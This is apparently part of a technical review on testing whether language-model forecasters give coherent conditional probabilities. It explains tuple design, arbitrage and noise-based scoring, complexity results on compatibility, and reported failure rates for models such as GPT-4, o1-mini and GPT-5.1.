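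### Conditions that have nothing to do with the event

If E is irrelevant to H, a coherent forecaster gives H the same probability with or without E. It is less certain whether language models do this. The nearest evidence comes from *If Probable, Then Acceptable* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), which studied how models judge sentences of the form "If A, then B". It used 144 such sentences from an earlier psychological experiment, set in 12 everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Nicole has pale, sensitive skin. A supports B in the conditional that she will get sunburned if she sunbathes, and counts against B in the conditional that she will stay pale if she sunbathes. A is irrelevant to B in the conditional that she will get sunburned if she knows what a computer is.

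Four models, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for how acceptable it was and how probable it was. They also saw a split version that began "Suppose A" and rated how probable B was on the same scale, which measures the conditional probability itself.

Every model rated whole sentences higher when the conditional probability was higher. Relevance also affected the ratings in every model except the larger Llama with a plain prompt, where the effect fell just short of significance. After allowing for conditional probability, the larger Qwen model rated supporting conditionals about 30 points higher than irrelevant ones. It also responded less to conditional probability when A was irrelevant. Humans in the original experiment responded to both conditional probability and relevance more systematically than the models did.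 Larger models were not reliably closer to humans.

A tester should therefore ask "Suppose the minister leaves. How probable is it that the government will call an early election?" rather than "How probable is it that if the minister leaves, the government will call an early election?" Answers to the second form may mix the conditional probability with a feeling about how well the two halves go together. Orth and colleagues used the first form as their standard of comparison, so they did not test whether irrelevance also distorts answers to it. Their models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

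If irrelevance does distort those answers, it could produce quite large gaps. Suppose a model gives H 0.35 on its own but 0.25 under any unrelated condition. Total probability then gives 0.25 whatever the forecast for E, a gap of 0.10. The incoherence is real, but it concerns questions nobody would ask, and a relevance filter keeps it from dominating the results. Orth and colleagues also found that adding three worked examples to the prompt made some models more sensitive to conditionals in which A undermines B, and they suspect that their random choice of examples was the cause. A prompt with worked conditional questions should include some in which the condition raises the probability and some in which it lowers it.

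### Supposing an event and learning of it

To make a conditional forecast, a forecaster supposes that some event E occurs. Forecasters learn of real events through reports, which don't appear at random, so the right answer after learning of E can differ from the right answer when supposing it.

Take a bank with a 30% chance of failing this year (H). Its finance chief may resign in the spring (E), with probability 0.50 if the bank is going to fail and 0.20 if it isn't. Reporters are already watching a bank in trouble, so they always report the resignation if the bank is heading for failure. If it isn't, they report it half the time. In 100 futures, the numbers are:

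| | Bank fails | Bank survives | Share in which the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Finance chief resigns | 15 | 14 | 15/29 = 0.52 |
| Finance chief resigns and the press reports it | 15 | 7 | 15/22 = 0.68 |

A forecaster that is asked to suppose the resignation should give a probability of 0.52. If it instead reads about the resignation in a newspaper, and accounts for how newspapers work, it should give 0.68. Both answers follow from the same beliefs, so the 0.16 difference is not an inconsistency.

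The bias can also run the other way. If banks heading for failure hid half of these resignations and the press reported all the others, the second row would have 7.5 failures and 14 survivals, and the answer would be 0.35. The two answers agree only if the press is equally likely to report a resignation whether or not the bank is going to fail.

A news report also usually contains more information than the condition. "The minister leaves by 30 June" covers both a quiet retirement in January and a furious resignation in June, but a news report describes one of them and has a date. If the report is from June, a good forecaster also takes into account that five months have passed without an early election.

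An updated forecast may therefore rightly differ from F(H|E), which matters for the experiments, covered in a later section, that put news in the prompt. Conditional questions should leave out phrases such as "it has been reported that" and state E in the question itself, separate from any background news. The forecasting prompt in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) instructs the model to treat established facts in the context as true. With a prompt like that, a stipulated event placed among the news items becomes something the model has learned rather than a hypothetical.

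### Telling a bad tuple from an incoherent forecaster

When a forecaster fails a check, several signs point to the questions:

- Models from different developers miss the same tuple by a similar amount and in the same direction.
- The gap closes when the tester pastes in the original criteria and changes nothing else.
- The model's written reasoning for one question relies on a deadline, threshold or source that the other questions lack.
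- The reasoning spends its time on whether E could happen, or on who would make it happen, and hardly gets to H.
- Failures cluster in tuples that came from one template or one topic.

None of these is conclusive. For instance, models trained on similar text may share a genuine error. The tester can settle most doubtful cases by rewriting the tuple and asking again, but she has to read some tuples to find the bad ones first.

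She should draw a random sample, say 50 tuples, that mixes passes with failures, and hide the scores from whoever reads them. A reader who knows that a tuple failed will look harder for an excuse. The reader then goes through the possible outcomes and writes down how each question would resolve. For the product rule, only three rows are possible:

| What happens | E | H given E | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
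| Minister leaves, early election | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister leaves, no early election | Yes | No | No |
| Minister stays | No | Void | No |

Testing awkward outcomes helps find faults in the questions. Suppose the minister resigns in March, returns in May, and the government calls an early election in October. The minister left office by 30 June, so E and the joint question resolve to yes. But if the body of the conditional question requires the minister to be out of office on 30 June, that question is void. The resolutions are then yes, void, yes, which is not a row in the table, so the tuple is malformed. Trying a death in office, an acting minister or an election called at midnight on the last day will reveal other faults.

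Paleka and colleagues reviewed individual questions with a form that had spaces for ambiguities, wrong or unintuitive criteria, missing edge cases and a rewritten version. One question, about facial recognition in Britain, accepted reports from three major news organisations and gave a few examples. The reviewer asked which organisations would count, and the rewritten version lists six. The same form works for tuples if the reader adds the table of outcomes.

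A small sample leaves the share of malformed tuples uncertain. If the tester finds none among 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If she finds five, her estimate is 10%, but anything from 3% to 22% is plausible. She can use this estimate to roughly correct the failure rate. If 10% of tuples are malformed, 40% of all tuples fail, and every malformed tuple fails, then the well-formed ones fail at a rate of about (40 − 10)/90, or 33%. If some malformed tuples pass by luck, the corrected rate is higher. The correction matters most when she compares conditional checks with negation checks, which involve only one event and are easier to write correctly. A later section considers how much of the difference in failure rates malformed tuples could explain.

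## Collecting the forecasts and scoring the violation

Once the questions are sound, the tester collects the forecasts and measures how far they depart from Bayes' theorem. Careless collection can create inconsistencies or hide them.

### One question per session

Each question in a tuple should go to the forecaster in its own session, with no memory of the others. A model that sees all of them in one conversation can multiply its first two answers to get the joint forecast, and the product-rule check then tests only its arithmetic. Paleka and colleagues query every question separately. Systems in everyday use often work this way too. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* gives the example of a program that sends a customer's message to billing if a model thinks it probably asks for a refund, and to first-line support if the model thinks it probably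 asks for something else. The model answers the two questions separately, so the two probabilities may not add up to 1.

If planners intend to paste five linked questions into one conversation, the tester should run the check that way as well. A model that passes in one conversation and fails in separate sessions can apply the rule but doesn't apply it unprompted. Andrews and Sarkar caution that either result describes the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything worth calling its beliefs.

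The model version, instructions and available information should also stay the same across the tuple. With web search, a forecaster may find a new article between the question about E and the question about both events. Giving every session the same saved set of articles prevents this.

The tester also has to turn replies into numbers. Paleka and colleagues used two kinds of forecaster. One had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. The other reasoned in writing first, and gpt-4o-mini then extracted the probability from the text, because the researchers worried that a fixed answer format would harm the reasoning. Extraction can go wrong, especially with conditional questions, because the reasoning may mention F(E) and the joint probability before the final answer. The tester should keep the full replies and check a sample of the extracted numbers against them.

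The published prompt for the reasoning forecaster has a backwards instruction to give a small probability if the model thinks a NO is unlikely. Most models presumably understand the intended meaning, but a model that followed the instruction literally on one question of a tuple and not on the others would look badly incoherent.

### Repeated answers and rounding

A model may answer 48% the first time and 50% the second, and that is no reason to reject it. But random variation of this kind can cause failures. Suppose a forecaster's answers in the minister example are coherent on average, at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.18, but each single answer varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the tester takes one answer per question, about one tuple in five will fail the arbitrage test described below. If she averages five answers per question, fewer than one in a hundred will. (These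 figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.)

She should average each question's answers first and multiply afterwards. The median, which Fluri and colleagues used, is less sensitive to one wild answer.

Repeated answers also show how noisy this particular forecaster is. Write a for F(E), b for F(H|E) and c for F(H and E), and let s with a subscript be the standard deviation of each question's answers. With n answers per question, the standard error of the product-rule gap is approximately

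√(b²s_a² + a²s_b² + s_c²) / √n

In the example, the standard error is 0.06 with one answer per question and 0.027 with five. A gap of 0.10 between five-answer averages is nearly four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Paleka and colleagues leave tests based on a forecaster's own variation to future work, but the calculation is easy once each question has been asked several times.

Averaging also changes what the tester is testing. A planner who asks once gets a single noisy answer, so the tester should report scores for both single answers and averages. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* gives an extreme example of what averages can hide. A predictor gives probabilities for an event and its opposite, and four pairs of answers are equally likely: 0 and 0.5, 1 and 0.5, 0 and 0.75, and 1 and 0.25. No pair adds up to 1, but the averages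 are both 0.5, which is coherent.

Rounding is a separate problem, since many forecasters give round numbers. Suppose a forecaster's exact probabilities are 0.26 for E, 0.56 for H given E, and therefore 0.146 for both. Rounded to the nearest 10 points, they become 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Because both factors rounded up and the joint answer rounded down, the product is now 0.18, nearly double the joint answer, and the tuple fails.

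Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points gives 0.25, 0.55 and 0.15 instead, a gap of about 0.01. Rounding seldom causes a failure on its own, except where it turns an answer into 0 or 1, but it can badly distort small probabilities. A forecaster with exact values of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.03 will answer 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05, so its joint answer is two thirds too high.

Repeating the question doesn't reduce rounding error if the model returns 0.30 every time. The tester can ask for forecasts in whole percentage points, or in tenths of a point for forecasts below 5%, then count how many still end in 0 or 5.

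### The arbitrage score for the product rule

In the minister example, a bettor made a sure 10 cents on $1 tickets. At fixed prices, she could make a thousand times the profit by buying a thousand times as many tickets, so raw profit isn't a meaningful measure unless the bets are limited. Andrews and Sarkar limit the money staked. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also treats the size of the best Dutch book as a continuous penalty on a model's stated probabilities, because coherence alone is a yes-or-no property.

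Paleka and colleagues limit the profit by letting the prices move. They treat the forecaster's answers as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated bookmaker based on Robin Hanson's market scoring rules. If a trader moves the price of an event from 0.30 to 0.34 and the event happens, she gains ln 0.34 − ln 0.30, or about 13 cents, where ln is the natural logarithm. If it doesn't happen, she gets ln 0.66 − ln 0.70, a loss of about 6 cents. The further she pushes a price up, the less she gains from each extra step if the event happens and the more she loses if it doesn't, so her guaranteed profit has a maximum, which is the arbitrage score V.

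For the product rule, suppose the trader moves the prices a, b and c to p, q and pq. The last has to be the product of the other two, because prices that broke the rule would leave some sure profit unclaimed. Three outcomes are possible:

- The minister leaves and the government calls an early election. All three questions resolve to yes, and the profit is ln(p/a) + ln(q/b) + ln(pq/c).
- The minister leaves and there is no early election. The profit is ln(p/a) + ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) + ln((1 − pq)/(1 − c)).
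- The minister stays. The conditional question is void, so that trade pays nothing, and the profit is ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − pq)/(1 − c)).

The trader wants to maximize the smallest of these profits, so she chooses p and q to make all three equal. She can't do better, because once the prices are consistent, any further trade has an expected profit of zero or less at those prices and so can't raise her profit in every outcome.

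Let V be the common profit, and write V = ln K. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the three outcomes give three equations:

(pq)² = K × ab × c

p(1 − q)(1 − pq) = K × a(1 − b)(1 − c)

(1 − p)(1 − pq) = K × (1 − a)(1 − c)

Now add the second and third. On the left, p(1 − q) + (1 − p) equals 1 − pq, and on the right, a(1 − b) + (1 − a) equals 1 − ab. The result is

(1 − pq)² = K × (1 − ab)(1 − c)

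Take the square root of this equation and of the first one, and add them. The left side is pq + (1 − pq), which is 1:

1 = √K × [√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))]

Since V = ln K, the score is

V = −2 ln[ √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ]

Paleka and colleagues reach the same formula by solving for p and q first. In the minister example, p is 0.339, q is 0.666, and the joint price falls to 0.226.

| Trade | Minister leaves, early election | Minister leaves, no early election | Minister stays |
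|---|---|---|---|
| Moves F(E) from 0.30 to 0.339 | +0.123 | +0.123 | −0.058 |
| Moves F(H given E) from 0.60 to 0.666 | +0.105 | −0.181 | 0 |
| Moves F(H and E) from 0.28 to 0.226 | −0.214 | +0.072 | +0.072 |
| Total | +0.014 | +0.014 | +0.014 |

The forecaster's answers a and b appear in the formula only as the product ab. A forecaster that answered 0.20 and 0.90 instead of 0.30 and 0.60, with the same c, would get the same score, since both pairs multiply to 0.18. The formula is therefore the same as the one for a forecaster that is asked "will both happen?" twice in different words and answers ab and c. The score reduces to a comparison between two probabilities for the joint event, although, as Paleka and colleagues remark, it doesn't reduce to a comparison between two probabilities for E.

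V is roughly the squared gap divided by 4x(1 − x), where x is the midpoint of ab and c. When x is near 0.5, V is roughly the squared gap.

### The arbitrage score for the other checks

Paleka and colleagues score the total-probability check numerically. They report that deriving a closed formula by hand is infeasible and that their algebra software produced very convoluted expressions. Their program starts from the forecaster's answers and adjusts the prices in small steps, keeping the trader's profit equal in every outcome, until the prices are consistent and no adjustment can raise that profit further.

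The shortcut of adding equations turns out to work here too. Write h for F(H), d for F(H|not E), and M for ab + (1 − a)d, the value that F(H) ought to have. Let the trader move the price of H to r, and the other prices to p, q and s, in such a way that r = pq + (1 − p)s. The two outcomes in which the government calls an early election give

r × pq = K × h × ab

r × (1 − p)s = K × h × (1 − a)d

and these add up to r² = K × h × M. The two outcomes without an early election add up in the same way to (1 − r)² = K × (1 − h)(1 − M). Taking square roots and adding, as before, gives

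V = −2 ln[ √(hM) + √((1 − h)(1 − M)) ]

With F(H) = 0.35 and M = 0.32, V is about 0.001. The same argument works for the three-step check, which compares the product of its three factors with the joint answer for all three events. A tester can therefore write one short function that takes the two numbers that should be equal, and use it for all three of the benchmark's conditional checks. She can test the function against the numerical program. Bayes inversion doesn't simplify this way, so it requires the numerical method or the score described next.

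### The noise-based score

The arbitrage score measures an inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. The noise-based score compares the inconsistency with the random error that a careful forecaster might make.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it n times, and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. If the true probability is T, the reported share is T plus a random error with a variance of about T(1 − T)/n. They assume errors on different questions are independent and follow a bell curve, and ask how large a gap these errors would produce.

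For the product rule, a small error in a changes the product by b times that error, and a small error in b changes it by a times that error. Adding the variances and including the error in c gives the bottom half of the score:

|ab − c| / √( b²a(1 − a) + a²b(1 − b) + c(1 − c) + 0.001 )

For total probability, the score is

|M − h| / √( h(1 − h) + a²b(1 − b) + (1 − a)²d(1 − d) + (b − d)²a(1 − a) + 0.001 )

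The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a forecaster is completely certain. The true probabilities are unknown, so the formulas use the forecaster's own answers instead. The formulas also drop products of two errors, which are tiny if the errors are small.

The same method gives a score for Bayes inversion. If g is F(E|H), the score is the gap |ab − hg| divided by the square root of b²a(1 − a) + a²b(1 − b) + g²h(1 − h) + h²g(1 − g) + 0.001.

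Independence of errors is the weakest assumption. A model that overrates the chance of an early election will probably do so in every question that mentions one, and shared errors can partly cancel in the gap or add to it.

### Where to draw the line

Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as failed if its arbitrage score is 0.01 or more. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, for a total of 1.1 instead of 1, would score about that much. The researchers acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold.

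For the noise-based score, they chose numbers that would give a similar cutoff. They assumed 400 simulated runs, which gives the error a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(T(1 − T)), and allowed gaps of up to 2.58 standard deviations, which covers 99% of random gaps. The tolerance is then 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129, so a negation pair of 0.5 and 0.59, which scores 0.128, just passes.

| Check in the minister example | Gap | Arbitrage score | Noise-based score | Result |
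|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.18 | Fails both |
| Total probability | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.05 | Passes both |

The Bayes inversion answers also pass easily, with a noise-based score of about 0.01.

The two scores can disagree near the threshold for failure. If the forecaster had given 0.25 for the joint question, it would have passed on the arbitrage score (0.007) and narrowly failed on the noise-based score (0.131). A tester should choose a score before seeing the answers, and shouldn't compare failure rates based on different scores.

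If the forecaster fails the noise-based test, she also can't conclude that something other than noise is at work. The 400 runs are an assumption about an ideal forecaster, and Paleka and colleagues stress that they are not an estimate of how much any real one varies. This assumption allows an error with a standard deviation of at most 0.025, but rounding forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points alone produces an error of about 0.029. She can tell whether the forecaster is noisier than the formula assumes only by asking it the same questions repeatedly.

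A single failure rate also depends heavily on the tolerance chosen, because a tuple that scores 0.0101 counts the same as one that scores 0.1. Reporting failure rates at several tolerances helps, for example 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.04, which correspond to gaps of about 5, 10 and 20 percentage points when the probabilities are near 0.5. The average score reflects the size of every violation, and averages of arbitrage scores from different checks are all in dollars of profit. But noise can only raise the average. The coherent forecaster whose answers vary by 0.05 would average about 0.006 in the minister example, more than half the tolerance of 0.01.

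### Small joint probabilities

Both scores penalize an error more when it is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. The earlier negation score of Fluri and colleagues gives answers of 0.5 and 0.6 the same penalty as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, because each pair sums to a total 0.10 away from 1. The arbitrage score is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

This extra strictness isn't enough for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.05 for E, 0.60 for H given E, and 0.05 for both happening. The product of the first two is 0.03, so the joint forecast is two thirds too high. It also implies that the government is certain to call an early election if the minister leaves, though the forecaster put that at 60%. V is about 0.003 and the noise-based score is about 0.08, so the tuple easily passes both tests.

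The table shows the joint answers that the arbitrage tolerance accepts for different values of the product.

| F(E) × F(H given E) | Lowest joint answer that passes | Highest joint answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At a product of 0.01, a forecaster can overstate the joint probability fourfold and still pass. Joint probabilities are smaller than the probabilities they combine, so a benchmark built from fairly unlikely events will have many tuples in the top rows. The problem is worse for the three-step check, which multiplies three numbers. A low failure rate on such a question set is weak evidence that a forecaster is consistent.

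The tester should report the relative error, which is the joint answer divided by the product, whenever either number is below about 0.10 or someone will use the forecasts to plan for rare and costly events. The difference between 3% and 5% matters a great deal to an insurer pricing the risk of a flood and a power failure in the same year. The median is a better summary of relative errors than the average, because one product close to zero can produce an enormous ratio. Rounding also distorts relative errors the most, so they mean little unless she has asked for fine-grained answers.

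A few answers of exactly 0 can dominate an average score, so it is worth reporting how many there were. If the forecaster gives a probability of 0 that the minister leaves but 0.05 that both events happen, V is 0.051, about twenty times the score for 0.03 against 0.05.

Both scores also discard the direction of the error, which is often the best clue to its cause. If a forecaster confuses the conditional question with the joint one, its joint answers will exceed the products almost every time. Random errors should put the joint answer above the product about half the time. In fifty tuples, chance would usually put between 18 and 32 joint answers above their products, so forty would point to a systematic error. The tester should report both the direction and the size of the error, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out when signed errors are averaged.

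### Checking many conditional answers at once

A forecaster in regular use may answer thousands of linked questions, and checking them a few at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates for the same post a 50% chance of being appointed, and gives any two a 0% chance of being appointed together. The forecasts for any two candidates are coherent, but the three chances add up to 150%.

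With a modest number of events, the tester can check all the forecasts together by listing the possible outcomes, as Andrews and Sarkar do. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) does this for conditional probabilities too, and checks whether any probabilities for the outcomes fit all the stated ones. In its small example, the probability of A given B is 0.5, the probability of B is 0.5 and the probability of A is 0.1. These can't all hold, because A and B would then happen together with a probability of 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 for A. But the number of outcomes doubles with each added event, so ten events have 1,024 possible outcomes and thirty have over a billion.

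Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) examines whether anyone can verify in polynomial time (roughly, with work that stays manageable as the problem grows) that a predictor's answers to many conditional questions are self-consistent. The question comes from AI safety, where some researchers want to base safety on honest predictions of unwanted outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes such a design, the Scientist AI. Its predictor is trained to estimate the probability of one statement given others, and the argument for its safety depends on those estimates being honest. Honest estimates can still be mistaken, but an outsider who showed that the estimates don't fit any single set of probabilities would know that at least some of them were wrong.

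In *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, Emerson (2026) proves results about the closely related problem of deciding whether any single joint distribution fits two sets of conditional probabilities supplied by a model. One set gives the probabilities of x given y and the other gives those of y given x, where x and y can each take an enormous number of values. Each set comes from a compact program, in a form general enough to simulate many neural networks.

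If the two sets conflict and none of the probabilities is zero, two values of x and two of y are enough to prove it. For yes/no events, the ratio of the odds must be the same in both directions. In the example, the forecaster gives an early election a probability of 0.60 if the minister leaves and 0.20 if the minister stays, so the ratio of the odds is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. The odds that the minister left given an early election, divided by the odds given no early election, must also equal 6. Since the forecaster gave 0.50 for the minister having left given an early election, it should give 1/7, or about 0.14, given no early election. This check needs only four conditional questions, so it is a useful addition to Bayes inversion.

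Conversely, if every such set of four values passes, there is a joint distribution that fits. But there are far too many sets to try them all, and Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no polynomial-time method can settle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a logical formula into two sets of conditional probabilities that agree except where the formula is false. Checking that they are consistent is then as hard as checking that the formula is true for every input.

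Allowing zero probabilities makes the problem PSPACE-complete, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than co-NP. When both sides of the four-value test are zero, they are equal whatever the other probabilities are, so the test can miss a conflict. Emerson repeats a three-by-three example from earlier work that passes every four-value test but is still inconsistent. A chain of six comparisons between neighbouring outcomes leads back to the starting point and implies that the first outcome is one eighth as likely as itself.

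These results concern the worst case and exact equality, so a tester can still find common inconsistencies. If 1% of the four-value tests would fail, 300 chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including a failure. If all 300 pass, that is decent evidence that fewer than about 1% of all the tests would fail. Some could still fail, and someone could deliberately hide an inconsistency in one small part of a large model.

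Emerson also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, two compact sets of conditional probabilities can be perfectly compatible even though no compact program computes their joint distribution. So in very large problems, a model could give consistent conditional forecasts but have no practical way to compute the matching joint forecast.

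## How often language models break the conditional rules

The best-known failure rates for conditional forecasts come from two studies, published in 2023 and 2024, of models that their makers have since replaced. The rates are high, but they may not apply to today's models.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Bayes' rule

For the earlier study, Fluri and colleagues started with 380 forecasting questions and expanded them to 1,220 by adding negations, rewordings and other variants. The set contains 175 negation pairs and the 51 Bayes tuples described earlier. The rest test rewordings and quantities that can only move one way over time, such as a sprint record. The negation pairs exclude questions due to resolve before 2025, in case the outcomes were in the models' training data.

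A negation pair counts as a strong violation if the sum of its two answers differs from 1 by more than 0.2, and a Bayes tuple counts as one if its gap is more than 0.04. The table gives the share of strong violations at two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

| Model | Temperature | Negation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 52.6% | 68.6% |
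| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 8.6% | 74.5% |

GPT-4 broke the negation rule far less often than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it also improved clearly on reworded questions and on quantities that move in only one direction. It showed no reliable gain on Bayes' rule. At temperature 0, GPT-4 had strong violations on 30 of the 51 tuples and GPT-3.5-turbo on 35. At temperature 0.5, GPT-4 had them on 38 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 33. With so few tuples, chance could easily produce a difference of five in either direction. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complex checks might keep exposing failures even if models improved drastically.

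The table's two columns aren't comparable, because the tolerance for a negation pair is five times as wide as the tolerance for a Bayes check. GPT-4's average negation score of 0.10 means it missed by 10 percentage points on average. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap, so its average of 0.25 corresponds to an average gap of at least 0.06, and possibly much more. The averages therefore don't show which rule GPT-4 broke by more.

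Part of GPT-4's gain on negation also came from interpreting the question correctly. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes missed the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated event but then gave the probability of the original one. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times instead of rewording it, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

The study also tested two prompts meant to improve consistency. The first told the model to write out the opposite question and then answer both. This reduced GPT-4's strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but raised its rate of strong Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The second told the model to restate the question in a standard form before answering. With this prompt, the rate of strong Bayes violations was 62.7% for GPT-4 and 45.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo, the lowest in the study. Across the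 two temperatures and the two extra prompts, the larger model, GPT-4, did worse if anything, with strong violations on 59% to 75% of the Bayes tuples, compared with 45% to 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

### The ten-check benchmark

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models in 2024: OpenAI's gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step. Each forecaster except o1-preview answered 500 tuples for each of ten checks, 200 built from questions on forecasting sites and 300 from news articles. o1-preview answered only 50 per check because of the cost.

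A language model wrote the news questions from articles about events in the summer of 2024, after every tested model's training data ended. Articles mostly cover things that happened, so nearly all such questions would resolve to yes. To balance them, the researchers had a model swap the key people or places in a question while keeping its theme. They built another 3,000 tuples, 300 per check, from a separate set of 900 machine-written questions that all resolve by 2028.

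The next table gives the share of tuples that failed the arbitrage test, at a tolerance of 0.01, for negation and the three conditional checks.

| Model and questions | Negation | Product rule | Three-step | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, news | 43% | 88% | 85% | 27% |
| o1-mini, forecasting sites | 58% | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| o1-mini, news | 52% | 66% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought, 2028 | 49% | 66% | 65% | 35% |

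The models broke the product rule more often than the negation rule in every row except the second, where they broke it less often. GPT-4o-mini broke the product rule twice as often as negation. The models broke the total probability rule less often than negation in every row. The difference between 52% and 54% in the third row is within the margin of error, which is about 6 percentage points for a rate from 300 tuples.

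The choice of questions mattered about as much as the choice of check. The same model, o1-mini, failed the product rule on 41% of tuples from forecasting sites and 66% of tuples from news, while its negation rate went slightly down. A single failure rate for "the product rule" therefore says little unless it comes with the question set. (A later section looks at why the order of the checks changes.)

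A model can break one rule more often than another but by a smaller average amount. On news questions, o1-mini failed more product-rule tuples than negation tuples, but its average arbitrage score was 0.07 on the product rule and 0.08 on negation. On the forecasting-site questions, the averages were 0.04 and 0.07. A forecaster that gives 0.50 to an event and 0.75 to its opposite gets a negation score of 0.07. The forecaster in the minister example would get a product-rule score of 0.04 if its product was 0.18 and its joint answer was 0.36. A few very bad tuples may account for much of these averages, but the averages are too large to be rounding errors.

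Using the noise-based score changes the ranking. Negation rates hardly move, since the two tolerances nearly coincide for a negation pair. The conditional rates rise, some of them a lot:

| Model and questions | Negation | Product rule | Three-step | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, forecasting sites | 61% | 52% | 45% | 69% |
| o1-mini, news | 56% | 70% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought, 2028 | 50% | 71% | 89% | 50% |

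On this score, total probability is the worst of the four checks for o1-mini on forecasting-site questions, and it ties with negation for GPT-4o. The three-step check becomes GPT-4o's worst by a wide margin. Whether models do worse on total probability than on negation therefore depends on the score used. The product rule ranks the same relative to negation on both scores, in all three rows.

The other six checks in the benchmark have no conditional questions. They give some idea of how much of a model's inconsistency has nothing to do with conditions. These are o1-mini's arbitrage failure rates:

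| Check | What it requires | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same answer to a reworded question | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | An event is no likelier than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
| And | The joint forecast stays within the limits that the two single forecasts set | 24% | 23% |
| Or | The forecast for "at least one" stays within such limits too | 48% | 48% |
| And-or | The two single forecasts add up to the "both" and "at least one" forecasts | 65% | 57% |
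| But | "At least one" equals the first event plus the second without the first | 60% | 63% |

On forecasting-site questions, o1-mini gave inconsistent probabilities to reworded versions of the same question 56% of the time, a higher failure rate than on any of the three conditional checks. Its 41% failure rate on the product rule is therefore not enough to show that it has particular trouble with conditional probability. On news questions, the product rule had the highest failure rate of all ten checks, with the "but" check close behind.

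Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the product rule's arbitrage score, the correlation was 0.92 on forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on news questions. For total probability, it was only 0.20 and −0.11. With the noise-based score, total probability reached 0.77 on the first set but 0.06 on the second. The 0.92 probably overstates the relationship because it is the highest of forty correlations (ten checks, two question sets, two scores), but the product rule's other three were all at least 0.69. The product rule also correlated more strongly with the Brier score than did error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language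 models, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for later ones. They also left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

### Recent models on forecasting questions

No one seems to have published results from running the conditional checks on future events with a 2026 frontier model. The rates above come from models that are about two years old, and a current model could do much better or fail in different ways.

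*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) is the closest thing to a rerun. It used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, into a forecaster called OpenForecaster-8B, and tested both models on the 2028 tuples from all ten checks. Training made the model more consistent on most checks. The average arbitrage score fell by 75% on the "and" check, 67% on consequence and 33% on paraphrase. Consistency on negation got worse, which is a reason not to judge a model's consistency by negation alone. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how frontier models would do.

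In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger forecaster, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with news search. They took questions released between May and July 2026 from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones. The related questions covered negations, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and chains such as winning by at least 1% and winning by at least 5%, but none of them was conditional.

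GPT-5.1's average squared error on negation was 0.047, a typical miss of about 0.22, such as giving 0.50 to an event and 0.72 to its opposite. For probabilities near 0.5, the squared error is on roughly the same scale as o1-mini's average arbitrage score of 0.07 to 0.08, though the questions differ. On sets of three or more outcomes, GPT-5.1's probabilities typically summed to a total about 0.47 away from 1. Separate web searches for each question may have added to both errors.

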